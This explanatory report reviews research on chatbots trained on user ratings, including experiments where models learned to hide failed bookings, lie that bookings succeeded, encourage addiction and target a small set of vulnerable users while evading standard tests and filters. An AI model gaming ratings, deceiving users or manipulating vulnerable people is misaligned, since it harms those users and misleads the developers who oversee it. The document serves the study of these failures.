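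*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that many people had grown fond of GPT-4o's manner and protested when OpenAI replaced the model in August 2025. Goedecke argues that the April backlash didn't show that users dislike sycophancy. He thinks HH's flattery was clumsy, and so heavy that engineers who knew AI well recognized it. A model that flattered users more subtly might have kept HH's good ratings and avoided the ridicule. GG had already been flattering users for about a month when OpenAI released HH, and OpenAI later made GG the default again.

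## Training experiments with simulated user feedback

Although outsiders can't retrain ChatGPT without its thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to see whether the flattery of April 2025 disappears, they can train a smaller model on ratings and see what it learns. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment about five months before OpenAI's update, using language models in place of users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they report that the trained chatbots learned to encourage addictions, lie about failed bookings and agree with extreme political views.

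The researchers call this feedback gaming, which means getting good ratings in ways the developer didn't want, such as deception or manipulation. They call a user "gameable" if a chatbot can get a positive rating from them by harmful means.

### The four settings

The chatbot in most of the experiments was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. The researchers placed it in four invented services and had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generate roughly 128,000 opening situations so that training never repeated one.

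| Setting | Situation | What raised the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A user with a problem such as gambling or anger confides in a therapy chatbot | Encouraging the problem behaviour |
| Booking-assistance | A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool always fails and the user can't see the error | Hiding the failure |
| Action-advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Nudging the user to try it |
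| Political-questions | A user's question reveals their politics | Agreeing with them |

In action-advice, another model estimated how likely the user was to go ahead with the action. Users who went ahead had a good experience, which could improve their ratings of the chatbot's later replies.

The chatbot wrote only one or two replies in each conversation. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became too unstable to make the chatbot noticeably more harmful. The study is therefore better evidence about manipulative replies than about a persona like Sydney, which mostly appeared in long chats.

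### One round of training

In therapy-talk, each conversation started with a message from the user and a user profile, written as notes the chatbot had supposedly kept from earlier chats. A typical user had been trying to stop gambling, felt tempted to start again and asked what the chatbot thought. The chatbot wrote one reply.

Another copy of Llama-3-8B then rated the reply from 1 to 10 on the user's behalf. Its instructions described what this user wanted, such as a chatbot that would "affirm their decision to overspend". The researchers took the probability $p_k$ that the model assigned to each rating $k$ and calculated the average

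$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,p_k$$

so a reply with a 50% chance of a 7 and a 25% chance each of a 6 and a 9 would score 7.25.

The researchers ranked the conversations by score and treated the top sixteenth as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs. Out of 160 conversations, that gives ten of each, and they did not train on the other 140. They chose this indirect method because the rating model was very bad at following instructions to click thumbs-up or thumbs-down only occasionally.

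The next step was training with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need two replies to the same prompt. For a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, KTO looks at

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

which measures how much more likely the reply has become than it was under a reference copy of the model. Training raises this quantity for replies with a thumbs-up and lowers it for replies with a thumbs-down. The updated chatbot then talked to a new batch of users. The researchers repeated the cycle until scores stopped rising and evaluated the version with the highest score, which is the one a developer would probably release.

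At first, nearly all the replies to the tempted gambler are sensible, but some focus on the risks while others spend more time sympathising with the urge. If the user wants approval, the sympathetic replies are more likely to reach the top sixteenth, so the next version of the chatbot sympathises a little more. Its replies vary around that new level, and the most approving ones are again more likely to be selected.

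### What the chatbots learned

The researchers first made all users gameable. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings and became more extreme as training continued. The therapy chatbot endorsed drug use, theft and violence. In the action-advice setting, the chatbot left out the drawbacks of the risky choice, and users went ahead with it far more often.

The booking chatbot learned several ways to avoid admitting an error. Sometimes it claimed that the booking had succeeded. At other times it asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong, or questioned whether the user wanted to travel in bad weather.

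GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged most of these behaviours, so the exact rates depend on its judgement. The researchers also found large increases in three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so the result wasn't limited to Llama. Some of the behaviour carried over to new situations. A chatbot trained only on action-advice consistently lied about bookings when the researchers moved it to the booking service.

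### Targeting a small minority

Real users of a therapy chatbot would not all want encouragement for a harmful habit, so the researchers ran therapy-talk again with a mixture of users. The notes described gameable users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The rating model also had different instructions for each group, so that gameable users rewarded encouragement and the others rewarded candour.

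Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while responding appropriately to everyone else. The researchers report in a forum post about the study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, that these users received almost as much harm at 2% as at larger shares. They suggest that the number of examples matters more than the share, just as a model can learn about Paris without Paris making up 5% of its training data. On that view, a group that supplied only 0.01% of a service's ten million ratings could still affect the model, because it would have supplied 1,000 of them. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

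The chatbot might have recognised vulnerable users because the notes called them gullible. To check, Williams and colleagues tried other cues, with half of the users gameable. In one test the only cue was the user's favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to encourage harm among people who liked red but not those who liked blue. It learned this faster than with the word "gullible", perhaps because the original safety training made it more careful with people described that way.

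When the opening message contained no cue, the chatbot had to infer the user's type over several turns, and it made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users. With equal numbers of conversations with each group, about a fifth of the harmful ones would involve users who wanted candour.

A simple calculation shows why clear cues matter so much when vulnerable users are rare. Suppose that a harmful reply gains $g$ points with a gameable user and loses $l$ points with anyone else. If the chatbot's information implies a probability $p$ that the user is gameable, the harmful reply has the higher expected rating when

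$$p\,g > (1-p)\,l$$

If the gain and loss are equal, $p$ has to be above 50%. At a base rate of 2%, that requires a cue more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others. A trait that appears only in gameable users' notes is easily enough, but a slightly needy tone in one message probably isn't. Real chatbots that remember earlier chats may have such cues, though the experiment doesn't show how clear they would be.

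### Why ordinary tests miss it

Suppose that 2% of users are vulnerable and that a chatbot encourages harm in 90% of its conversations with them, but never with anyone else. A tester writing as a typical user would find nothing with either 500 or 50,000 prompts, because none of them would suggest that the user is vulnerable. A random sample of 500 real conversations would contain about nine harmful ones, but someone would have to read the sample to find them because the users gave good ratings.

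Williams and colleagues ran their trained chatbots through three standard tests. The first measures whether a model changes its answers to quiz questions when the user suggests an answer. The second measures whether a model praises a poem or an argument more when the user claims to like it or to have written it. The third measures how toxic a model's text is when it completes unfinished sentences.

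Sycophancy and toxicity scores often barely changed, even when all users in training were gameable. Both rose slightly after training on therapy-talk and political questions, and stayed the same after training on booking-assistance. After training on action-advice, sycophancy fell while the harmful behaviour increased. When only 2% of therapy-talk users were gameable, the scores matched those of the original model.

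These tests can miss harmful behavior partly because they measure something else. A chatbot can answer quiz questions correctly and still tell a gambler to keep playing. The tests also lack the cues that can trigger the behavior, so a reader of the forum post suggested rerunning them with the vulnerable user's traits added. One of the researchers guessed that this would produce much more sycophantic and toxic results. It would help only if testers already knew which traits to add, and they would be unlikely to think of an arbitrary one such as a liking for red.

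The chatbot's written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning either. The researchers had a trained therapy chatbot explain its motives in a hidden scratchpad before it answered, and it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one test, 19 of 20 replies recommended an illegal drug even though, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain it would kill the user. These explanations are weak evidence of anything like intent, because they may not reflect how the model arrives at its answer and the researchers pressed unusually hard for motives in the prompt. But someone who checked only whether the reasoning sounded well-meaning would often have approved the reply.

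### What safety data and filters did

To keep the chatbot safe while it learned from ratings, Williams and colleagues added examples from two public safety datasets to every round of training. In some runs, these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. This reduced harm slightly in some settings but didn't remove it. In therapy-talk, the chatbot scored better on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, but its harmful behaviour largely remained, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the added safety data had worked.

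Their other approach was to have GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and veto harmful ones before training. They tried several versions:

- a plain question about whether the chatbot's behaviour was harmful
- the same question with a long list of principles
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with a veto above 2
- using vetoed replies as bad examples instead of discarding them

Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and combining two versions didn't give the sum of their benefits. The filters failed in two ways.

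In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter caught most of the seriously harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to produce them. The researchers think it extrapolated from milder ones. For example, if a reply that gently excuses gambling passes the filter and gets a better rating than one that discourages it, the chatbot can learn that approving of gambling more strongly earns more reward. The next version can then endorse gambling more strongly than any reply the filter let through.

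The filter vetoed a growing share of therapy-talk conversations, eventually almost 100%. A developer who plotted that share would have seen a clear warning sign, even though the filter was failing to fix the chatbot. The warning sign would be much harder to notice if only 2% of users were vulnerable, because the share of vetoed conversations could then rise by only about two percentage points.

In the booking-assistance task, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but encouraged it to deceive users in another way, by talking them out of booking. The filter let this through even though its instructions stated that users couldn't see errors and that hiding them was deceptive. The new behaviour is also harder for users to detect, because someone with no ticket eventually finds out that the chatbot lied, while someone who decides against a trip may never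 learn that the booking had failed.

Filtering may still be useful despite these results. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, and a better judge might recognise the discouragement. That would help less with the extrapolation problem, because those replies passed a filter that was working more or less as intended.

### Later experiments

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) repeated three of the settings with 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were gameable, and they measured how much more harmfully each chatbot treated these users than the others.

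In therapy-talk, larger models exploited vulnerable users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. Larger models were more harmful in action-advice and political-questions, where the correlations were +0.81 and +0.72. The Williams result held in some cases, but several of the larger models showed little or no harmful targeting in the therapy setting.

To find out why, the researchers changed action-advice step by step to make it more like therapy-talk. Presenting the chatbot as a therapist was enough to remove the link between larger size and greater harm. The relationship between size and harm came close to the therapy-talk pattern only after they also stated the users' vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in writing style. Larger models seem to respond more cautiously to an explicit warning about a user, but they also seem better at detecting and exploiting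 a validation-seeking tone.

The protection came from safety training. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as harmful in therapy-talk as the smallest chat models. Eshuijs and colleagues think their training method preserved some of this protection. Their method compares five replies to the same prompt, so a harmful reply can win only if the model already produces such replies fairly often. The original study's method picked the best ten of 160 different conversations, which gives a rare harmful reply more chances to enter training. This casts some doubt on Williams and colleagues' view that the choice of method hardly matters.

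Existing safety benchmarks were again generally poor predictors of harm. Of the seven tested, a sycophancy benchmark best predicted which models would become harmful in action-advice, with a correlation of −0.87 between safer scores and harm, but it had no significant relationship with harm in therapy-talk. The three researchers also rated 150 replies themselves. Their ratings agreed closely with the automatic harm scores on which replies were worse, but the automatic scores for the therapy and advice replies indicated less harm than the researchers' ratings did.

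A different pattern appears when the chatbot can't tell what users want. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot for emotional support on the reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They changed only the share of these users, from none to half. They then gave the chatbot 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and compared its replies with the community's verdicts.

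When training included no validation-seekers, the chatbot's rate of endorsing people who were at fault stayed at roughly a third. Each additional ten percentage points of validation-seekers raised that rate by about three to four points. The increase was nearly as large for people who explicitly asked to be told if they were wrong (11 points) as for people who made no request (13 points).

When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the chatbot instead targeted users who wanted validation. It endorsed at least 96% of them, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter than before with at-fault users who had other goals. This supports Williams and colleagues' finding but limits it to cases where the chatbot has a cue it can use to target users. Without such a cue, the chatbot's average behavior changes, and even a minority of users can shift it when the others do little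 to push back. In this training, replies that challenged the user were so rare that the ratings seldom rewarded them.

The chatbot also remained as good as before at separating the two groups of posters. Zhang and colleagues measured this with a standard index,

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of blameless people it endorses, $F$ is the share of at-fault people it endorses, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The original model's rates of 61% and 34% give a value of about 0.7. A model that endorsed 75% and 50% would have nearly the same value, although it would tell half of the people at fault that they had done nothing wrong. A test that checks only whether blameless people get more support would miss the change.

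The researchers' standard tests also missed the problem. Scores for sycophancy, warmth and emotional intelligence did not rise consistently, even in chatbots that endorsed at-fault people 6 to 25 points more often. When at-fault people asked for honesty, five of the six usable emotional-support models released by other groups also endorsed them more often than the models they were built from did. But these models differ from their originals in many ways, and a prediction the researchers registered in advance for two of them held for only one.

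The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that became broadly dishonest after training itself on conversations in which 10% of users were biased. Its scores on general knowledge, maths and coding stayed the same.

All the controlled experiments by these three teams, including those published in 2026, used fairly small models from 2023 and 2024. Their results therefore don't show how today's largest models would respond to the same training.

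### Whether simulated users are too easy to exploit

A reasonable objection to Williams and colleagues' study is that the researchers built the weakness into their simulated users. They told the rating model that gameable users wanted approval for harmful behaviour, so the study can't show that real people reward it. They also made the booking tool always fail, and told the chatbot that users wouldn't know about an error unless it reported one. In three of the four settings, the same model played both chatbot and user, so shared quirks may have made high ratings easier to get.

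The simulated ratings were also the only reward in the basic experiments, so Williams and colleagues' chatbots are closer to a product that puts nearly all its weight on user ratings than to one that mixes them with other rewards. Meta's chatbot had other rewards besides hearts. Han and colleagues consider trying several reward weights an effective way to limit side effects such as the chatbot's repeated goodbyes, though not a complete solution.

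Using a different simulator only partly answers the objection. *MIMESIS* (2026), which tests chatbots on a panel of nine simulated users, warns that simulators from different model families may share biases, and that its own results may not transfer to people. High simulated ratings also don't guarantee that a chatbot benefits its users, especially if its task is to persuade them.

Real users might be easier to exploit in some respects. Months of conversation reveal more about a user than a short profile does, and a popular chatbot collects far more ratings than these experiments used. A rating model with safety training may also give harmful advice a lower score than a person in distress would. Nobody knows whether these differences outweigh the others.

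Williams and colleagues had practical and ethical reasons not to use real people, since the experiment would have repeatedly given vulnerable users a chatbot that might encourage their addictions. They cite a separate experiment in which training on human judgements taught models to mislead their evaluators on factual and coding questions. This makes it more plausible that real feedback can reward deception, but the stakes in that experiment were lower and the evaluators weren't judging advice about their own lives.

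They also noticed that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do dangerous things happened on some of the few platforms known to train on forms of user feedback. This only hints that the training contributed, because those platforms offered companionship and so may have attracted more vulnerable users and given their chatbots riskier personas regardless of the training method.

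The result matters even if the simulated users are unlike most people. If a small group rewards harmful replies and the chatbot can recognise its members, training on ratings can make it treat them badly while behaving normally with everyone else. The experiments show that this can happen to a model that has already had safety training, and that common tests and filters can miss it. They can't show how many real users would give such ratings, or how often a commercial chatbot would learn to single them out.

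## How people rate flattering and manipulative replies

Researchers told the simulated users what to reward, but real people like agreement without being told to. In controlled experiments, people rated a flattering chatbot higher than a critical one and trusted it more, even though it made them less willing to apologise after a quarrel. In another experiment, a warm chatbot lost some of its appeal over a month while people's attachment to it grew. Records of real conversations are mostly consistent with these findings, but they are weaker evidence of cause and effect.

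### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. They studied what they call social sycophancy, which means affirming a user's actions or self-image. A chatbot can do this while disagreeing with what the user says, for example by telling someone who admits to having done something wrong that they did what was right for them.

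The researchers first measured how often 11 widely used models affirm users' actions. They used 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum that Zhang and colleagues also used, all by people the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed the poster's actions 51% of the time. They also affirmed 47% of statements about harmful behaviour, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

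In the first two experiments, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts adapted from such posts. They didn't know that Reddit users had judged the original poster to be wrong. Each participant read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done, then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. The first experiment also varied whether the reply's tone was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. In the second, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply, although AI had written every reply.

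In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The flattering chatbot affirmed users about as often as leading commercial systems do. The table shows the difference flattery made on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
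| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. The same effect appeared in the messages participants wrote, where 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

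The preference for flattery in the live chats was consistent but modest. The margin of error implies that quality ratings within each group had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If we pick one participant at random from each group, the chance that the one who got flattery gave the higher rating is roughly

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.46}{1.4\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 59\%$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This assumes bell-shaped ratings and ignores ties. A 59% preference would be hard to notice in a handful of conversations, but the experiment detected it easily with about 400 people per group. An A/B test on a popular chatbot would have far more users than that, and a reward model could learn the preference from the same kind of data.

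Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". A user who mistakes flattery for impartial judgment has little reason to click thumbs-down. In the second experiment, flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective.

People gave lower ratings to replies they believed came from AI, but those replies changed their view of the conflict just as much as other replies did. So a low rating doesn't show that a user has resisted the advice.

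The experiments compared approving replies with disapproving ones and had no neutral condition, because people often read neutral replies as approving. Part of the gap in ratings may therefore come from a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for flattery. This distinction matters less to a developer who trains on the ratings, because candid replies get lower ratings either way.

It is also unclear how often the flattery did harm in the live chats. Some participants may have been in the right, and nobody checked the other person's account. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem because outsiders had judged who was right, but participants had less at stake in them.

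*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, said that anyone can be susceptible. The researchers changed this to "almost anyone" in the published version. The effects persisted after they accounted for age, personality, attitudes to AI and other traits, but an average effect could still come from some people changing their minds a lot and others not at all.

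### A month with the same chatbot

Cheng and colleagues collected ratings right after one conversation, much as a thumbs button does. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested whether such early ratings last. They had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

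The chatbots differed in how much they tried to form a relationship with the user. A relationship-seeking chatbot joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have had life experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. The researchers controlled this with a steering vector, which is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. They added a multiple of it while the model wrote:

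$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal state, $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ is the dose. The study used five doses, from −1 for the coldest and most formal chatbot to +1 for the most relationship-seeking. A dose of 0 left the model, Llama-3.1-70B, unchanged. Steering allows finer control than a written instruction, and users can't easily override it through conversation.

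After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19.

An A/B test on the first day would therefore have overstated the later preference almost threefold, though it would still have correctly predicted which chatbot people would enjoy more after a month. Participants rated the warm and cold chatbots about equally helpful throughout, so the advantage was in how the conversation felt.

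Participants' attachment, measured by how sad they said they felt each week when conversations ended, rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with the relationship-seeking chatbots. Over the same period, participants felt less understood by their chatbot. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when they were about to lose access, so the approaching end of the study may explain part of it.

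Kirk and colleagues compared how each person's liking for the chatbot and sadness at parting from it changed over time. For 23% of participants, sadness rose as liking fell, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of dependence, though they did not diagnose anyone with an addiction. They estimate that giving people a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one would raise the share who develop this pattern by about 4.3 percentage points.

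To supplement what participants said about their feelings, the researchers let them choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. After a month, 44% did so, and the odds were about twice as high as after a single conversation. But people also said goodbye unusually often to the coldest chatbots, so the warm and cold groups did not clearly differ overall.

A month of talking to a warm chatbot made no measurable difference to people's emotional or social health compared with talking to a cold one. But at the end, people who had relationship-seeking chatbots rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future about 6 points higher out of 100.

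These results give developers a reason to be cautious about replacing thumbs ratings with return visits. If attachment brings people back after their enjoyment has declined, a chatbot could score well on return visits even though its users like it less than they once did. The experiment doesn't show how often this would happen, because it required participants to return every weekday. It also tested warmth, which is related to flattery but can exist without it, as when a warm chatbot tells someone that their plan is bad.

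### Rated conversations with Claude

Observational studies can cover far more people than experiments can and include problems that researchers couldn't ethically create. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average approval to conversations with Claude that could distort their beliefs, values or actions. The strength of this evidence depends on how the researchers identified those conversations.

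They began with about 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each for three risks, on a scale from none to severe:

- **Reality distortion:** the user may come to hold false beliefs, for example because Claude confirms that neighbours are spying on them.
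- **Value judgement distortion:** the user lets Claude decide what is right or wrong, such as whether they are a good person.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending a partner messages that Claude wrote.

The approximate rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the research.

| Risk | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
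| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

At least one moderate or severe risk appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. The ratings describe potential harm, because the researchers usually couldn't see what happened to the user afterwards.

To check the classifier, one person labelled 50 conversations for the three risks and for four related traits, such as the user's vulnerability. Opus's labels matched that person's 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. In a separate check, the first filter discarded about 12% of conversations with a moderate or severe risk. These error rates are low enough for rough estimates of how common the patterns are, but with only one labeller, it's unclear whether other people would agree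 with the labels.

The researchers then applied the same classification to conversations that users had rated. The higher approval held for all three risks and across subjects. This rules out the simple explanation that people click thumbs-down more in technical conversations because code either works or doesn't.

But the classification may have produced part of the result. The classifier was instructed to treat pushback from the user as a sign of lower risk, and to treat severe reality distortion as a case where the user rarely or never objects. People who object are probably more likely to click thumbs-down. If so, the classifier would tend to put satisfied users in the risky group.

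Suppose Claude confirms a false belief in 100 rated conversations, and average approval for all conversations is 80%. Eighty users accept the belief, and 90% of them give a thumbs-up. The other 20 object, and 40% of them give a thumbs-up. Approval across the 100 conversations is 80%, the same as average, so users as a whole don't prefer the distortion. But if the classifier flags only the 80 conversations without objections, the flagged conversations have 90% approval and seem to please people more than average.

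This example exaggerates the problem, because the classifier is instructed to allow for some pushback and to check whether the user gives in later. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the definition contributed to the result.

The study also can't show how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Cheng and colleagues' experiments made that comparison, and participants preferred the less careful reply. The experiments covered only conflicts between people, but they make it more likely that the pattern in Claude's ratings is partly real.

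All the conversations came from one company's chatbot, and that company's models classified them. Sharma and colleagues expect the rates to differ between chatbots because the models and their users differ. Few outsiders can check, although Anthropic has run a pilot in which three external institutions designed their own studies of Claude usage data.

### When users regret following the advice

Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that a risk had become real, such as a user acting on a false belief, or sending a message Claude had drafted and then writing something like "it wasn't me". Signs of actual reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of the December conversations, and signs of actual action distortion in 0.018%.

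Approval was well below average in conversations with signs of action distortion, and users expressed regret in many of them. It was above average when users had adopted false beliefs, and most of those users still held the beliefs, even though some had ended relationships or lost money because of them.

Approval was also low for actual value judgement distortion. This result deserves little weight because the researchers found no confirmed example to test the classifier on, and the December sample contained no cases.

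The researchers didn't follow the same users over time, so their results don't show that people change their ratings once they see the consequences. They compared conversations that contained regret with conversations that mostly didn't, and regret was one of the signs they used to define the category. People who write "you made me do stupid things" are likely to give low ratings.

The comparison does show that a thumbs button can record regret if the user returns to the same conversation. But if someone sends a drafted message, falls out with their partner and never reopens the chat, the data won't include their regret, though it will still include any thumbs-up they gave before sending the message.

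Recorded regret is too rare to change the overall picture. About 13,200 of the December conversations had a moderate or severe risk of action distortion, and only about 270 of those, or 2%, had signs that the user had acted in a way that conflicted with their values. Let $d$ be the share of raters who have noticed the harm when they click. If approval is $a$ among those who haven't noticed and $b$ among those who have, overall approval is

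$$(1-d)\,a + d\,b$$

With invented values of 90% for $a$ and 20% for $b$, overall approval at $d = 2\%$ is 88.6%. It falls below an average of 80% only if more than one rater in seven has noticed the harm. The real share of users who eventually regret the advice is probably well above 2%, but the ratings depend on how many notice the harm before they click.

The low approval for regretted actions is also based on few cases. If such actions were as common among the roughly 564,000 rated interactions as in the December sample, there would be only about 100.

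### What a preference model learned

Training on human judgements doesn't always reproduce the preferences in users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

The researchers used a language model to help write 360 conversations in which a user invited Claude to take over their judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated 32 replies to each. From each set, the researchers took $N$ replies, kept the one that the preference model scored highest, and checked whether it was disempowering, meaning that it did what the user had invited.

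If a share $p$ of the replies are disempowering, a model that always preferred such replies would select one with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

and a model that always avoided them would do so with probability $p^N$. With $p$ at 30% and $N$ at 8, these come to 94% and less than 0.01%. Anthropic's preference model stayed close to the starting share, so it neither encouraged nor discouraged these replies much.

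That is milder than the users' ratings would suggest. A likely reason is that its training also covered honesty and harmlessness, but the experiment didn't test that explanation. The prompts were artificial, so the result may not hold for ordinary conversations.

In some of the examples, it is also less obvious that the users were wrong. In one, a tired person with a deadline hadn't eaten by early afternoon and asked Claude to decide what they should do. The reply that counted as disempowering firmly told them to eat, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. The other reply gave similar advice but left the decision to them. The preference model scored the firm reply much higher, and many people would also prefer it.

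The researchers acknowledge that their automatic grader was inconsistent and sometimes treated replies with the same advice differently because one added a phrase like "you know best". A high rating for a firm answer may simply mean that the answer helped. The same caution applies to ratings from real users, since the risky conversations probably included some good advice.

### When people reject warmth and flattery

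Kirk and colleagues found that participants' engagement and attachment peaked at a warmth dose of 0.5, and that they liked the chatbot less at the maximum dose of 1. The maximum dose hadn't made its replies noticeably less coherent, so the researchers think that strong displays of emotion or claims of lived experience may have put people off.

They also placed 100 commercial and open models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale. The median model from 2025 was at about 0.28. If the scale carries over to other models, ratings would discourage a developer from making a typical chatbot extremely warm, but would still reward making it somewhat warmer. Goedecke makes a similar point about the April 2025 update to ChatGPT, that users may have rejected clumsy flattery rather than flattery itself.

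In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, flattery raised trust in the adviser's integrity by 0.61 points, but a warm, human-like tone reduced that gain by 0.57 points. The reduction was only just statistically significant. Some participants may have been suspicious of a reply that was both flattering and warm. The tone didn't significantly reduce ratings of quality or willingness to return, and flattery changed people's view of the conflict just as much when the tone was warm.

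Kirk and colleagues assigned some participants to discuss personal and emotional topics and others to discuss politics. The emotional conversations were more engaging at first, but across the whole month they had no clear advantage, and participants rated them about 4 points less helpful. After a month, the emotional group also had slightly worse emotional health than the political group, although a comparison with people who had only one conversation suggests that the emotional group had missed a benefit rather than been harmed.

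These findings are good evidence that people can tire of a warm chatbot or find it excessive, but weaker evidence that they can detect manipulation. Someone may dislike exaggerated praise and still accept a calm, confident reply that wrongly takes their side, as the participants who called the flattering chatbot objective seem to have done. To test this directly, researchers could show people manipulative and honest replies of equal warmth and ask which ones were meant to influence them.

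### Hostile personas and pleasing ones

None of these experiments tested a chatbot like Sydney. Cheng and colleagues' critical chatbot disapproved of what users had done, and Kirk and colleagues' coldest one was formal, but neither was designed to insult or threaten anyone. Their lower ratings therefore don't measure how people rate abuse.

Hostility is nevertheless easier for ratings to catch in principle, because the person being insulted usually knows it at once.

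| | Hostile persona | Pleasing but harmful persona |
|---|---|---|
| Likely response | Thumbs-down, or leaving without rating | Thumbs-up |
| Effect of collecting more ratings | A clearer warning | Stronger false reassurance |
| Effect of training on the ratings | Less hostility, if enough users rate it | More of the pleasing behaviour |
| What could reveal the problem | Finding and reading complaints | Checking conversations that users liked |

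The tendencies in the table have exceptions. Some people enjoy arguing with a rude chatbot, and some dislike being flattered. Manipulation can also get good or bad ratings, depending on the user. Kevin Roose was disturbed when Sydney declared its love for him, while some of the Claude users in Sharma and colleagues' study had set up romantic relationships with the chatbot themselves.

When reactions differ this much, an average can make a persona look ordinary. Suppose a chatbot becomes possessive and tells users to rely on it instead of their friends. Half of its raters are lonely, and 95% of them give a thumbs-up, compared with 55% of the rest. Overall approval is 75%, the same as for ordinary replies in the earlier example. A developer could find the disagreement by comparing the two groups, but might then keep the persona for lonely users because they rate it so highly. Training could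 have the same result without anyone choosing it, as in the experiments with simulated users.

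## What developers can do with user feedback

A developer can keep collecting ratings without training on them, and use them only to decide which conversations to read. Zvi Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to do this after the April 2025 update. Ratings kept out of the reward can't directly train a model to flatter users, and staff can still use them to find problems.

### Reading the conversations users rated

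OpenAI has turned some user reports into tests. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a test that measures how often the new model gets facts wrong in old ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds a check for whether the new model repeats the specific error the user reported. Astra repeated these errors significantly less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

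A developer could build the same kind of test from replies that users reported as rude or creepy. The developer would have to ask users for a reason, since a thumbs-down alone doesn't give one. The reports would also include very few flattering replies, because people rarely report replies that please them.

To find flattery, developers have to check the conversations that users liked. Anthropic's researchers did this by using a model to classify rated Claude conversations according to their potential to distort users' judgement. The hard part is defining harm without relying on whether the user objected.

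User ratings can still influence a chatbot after its developer stops training on them, if staff use them to choose which candidate version to release, as OpenAI did with HH.

### Offsetting the reward for pleasing people

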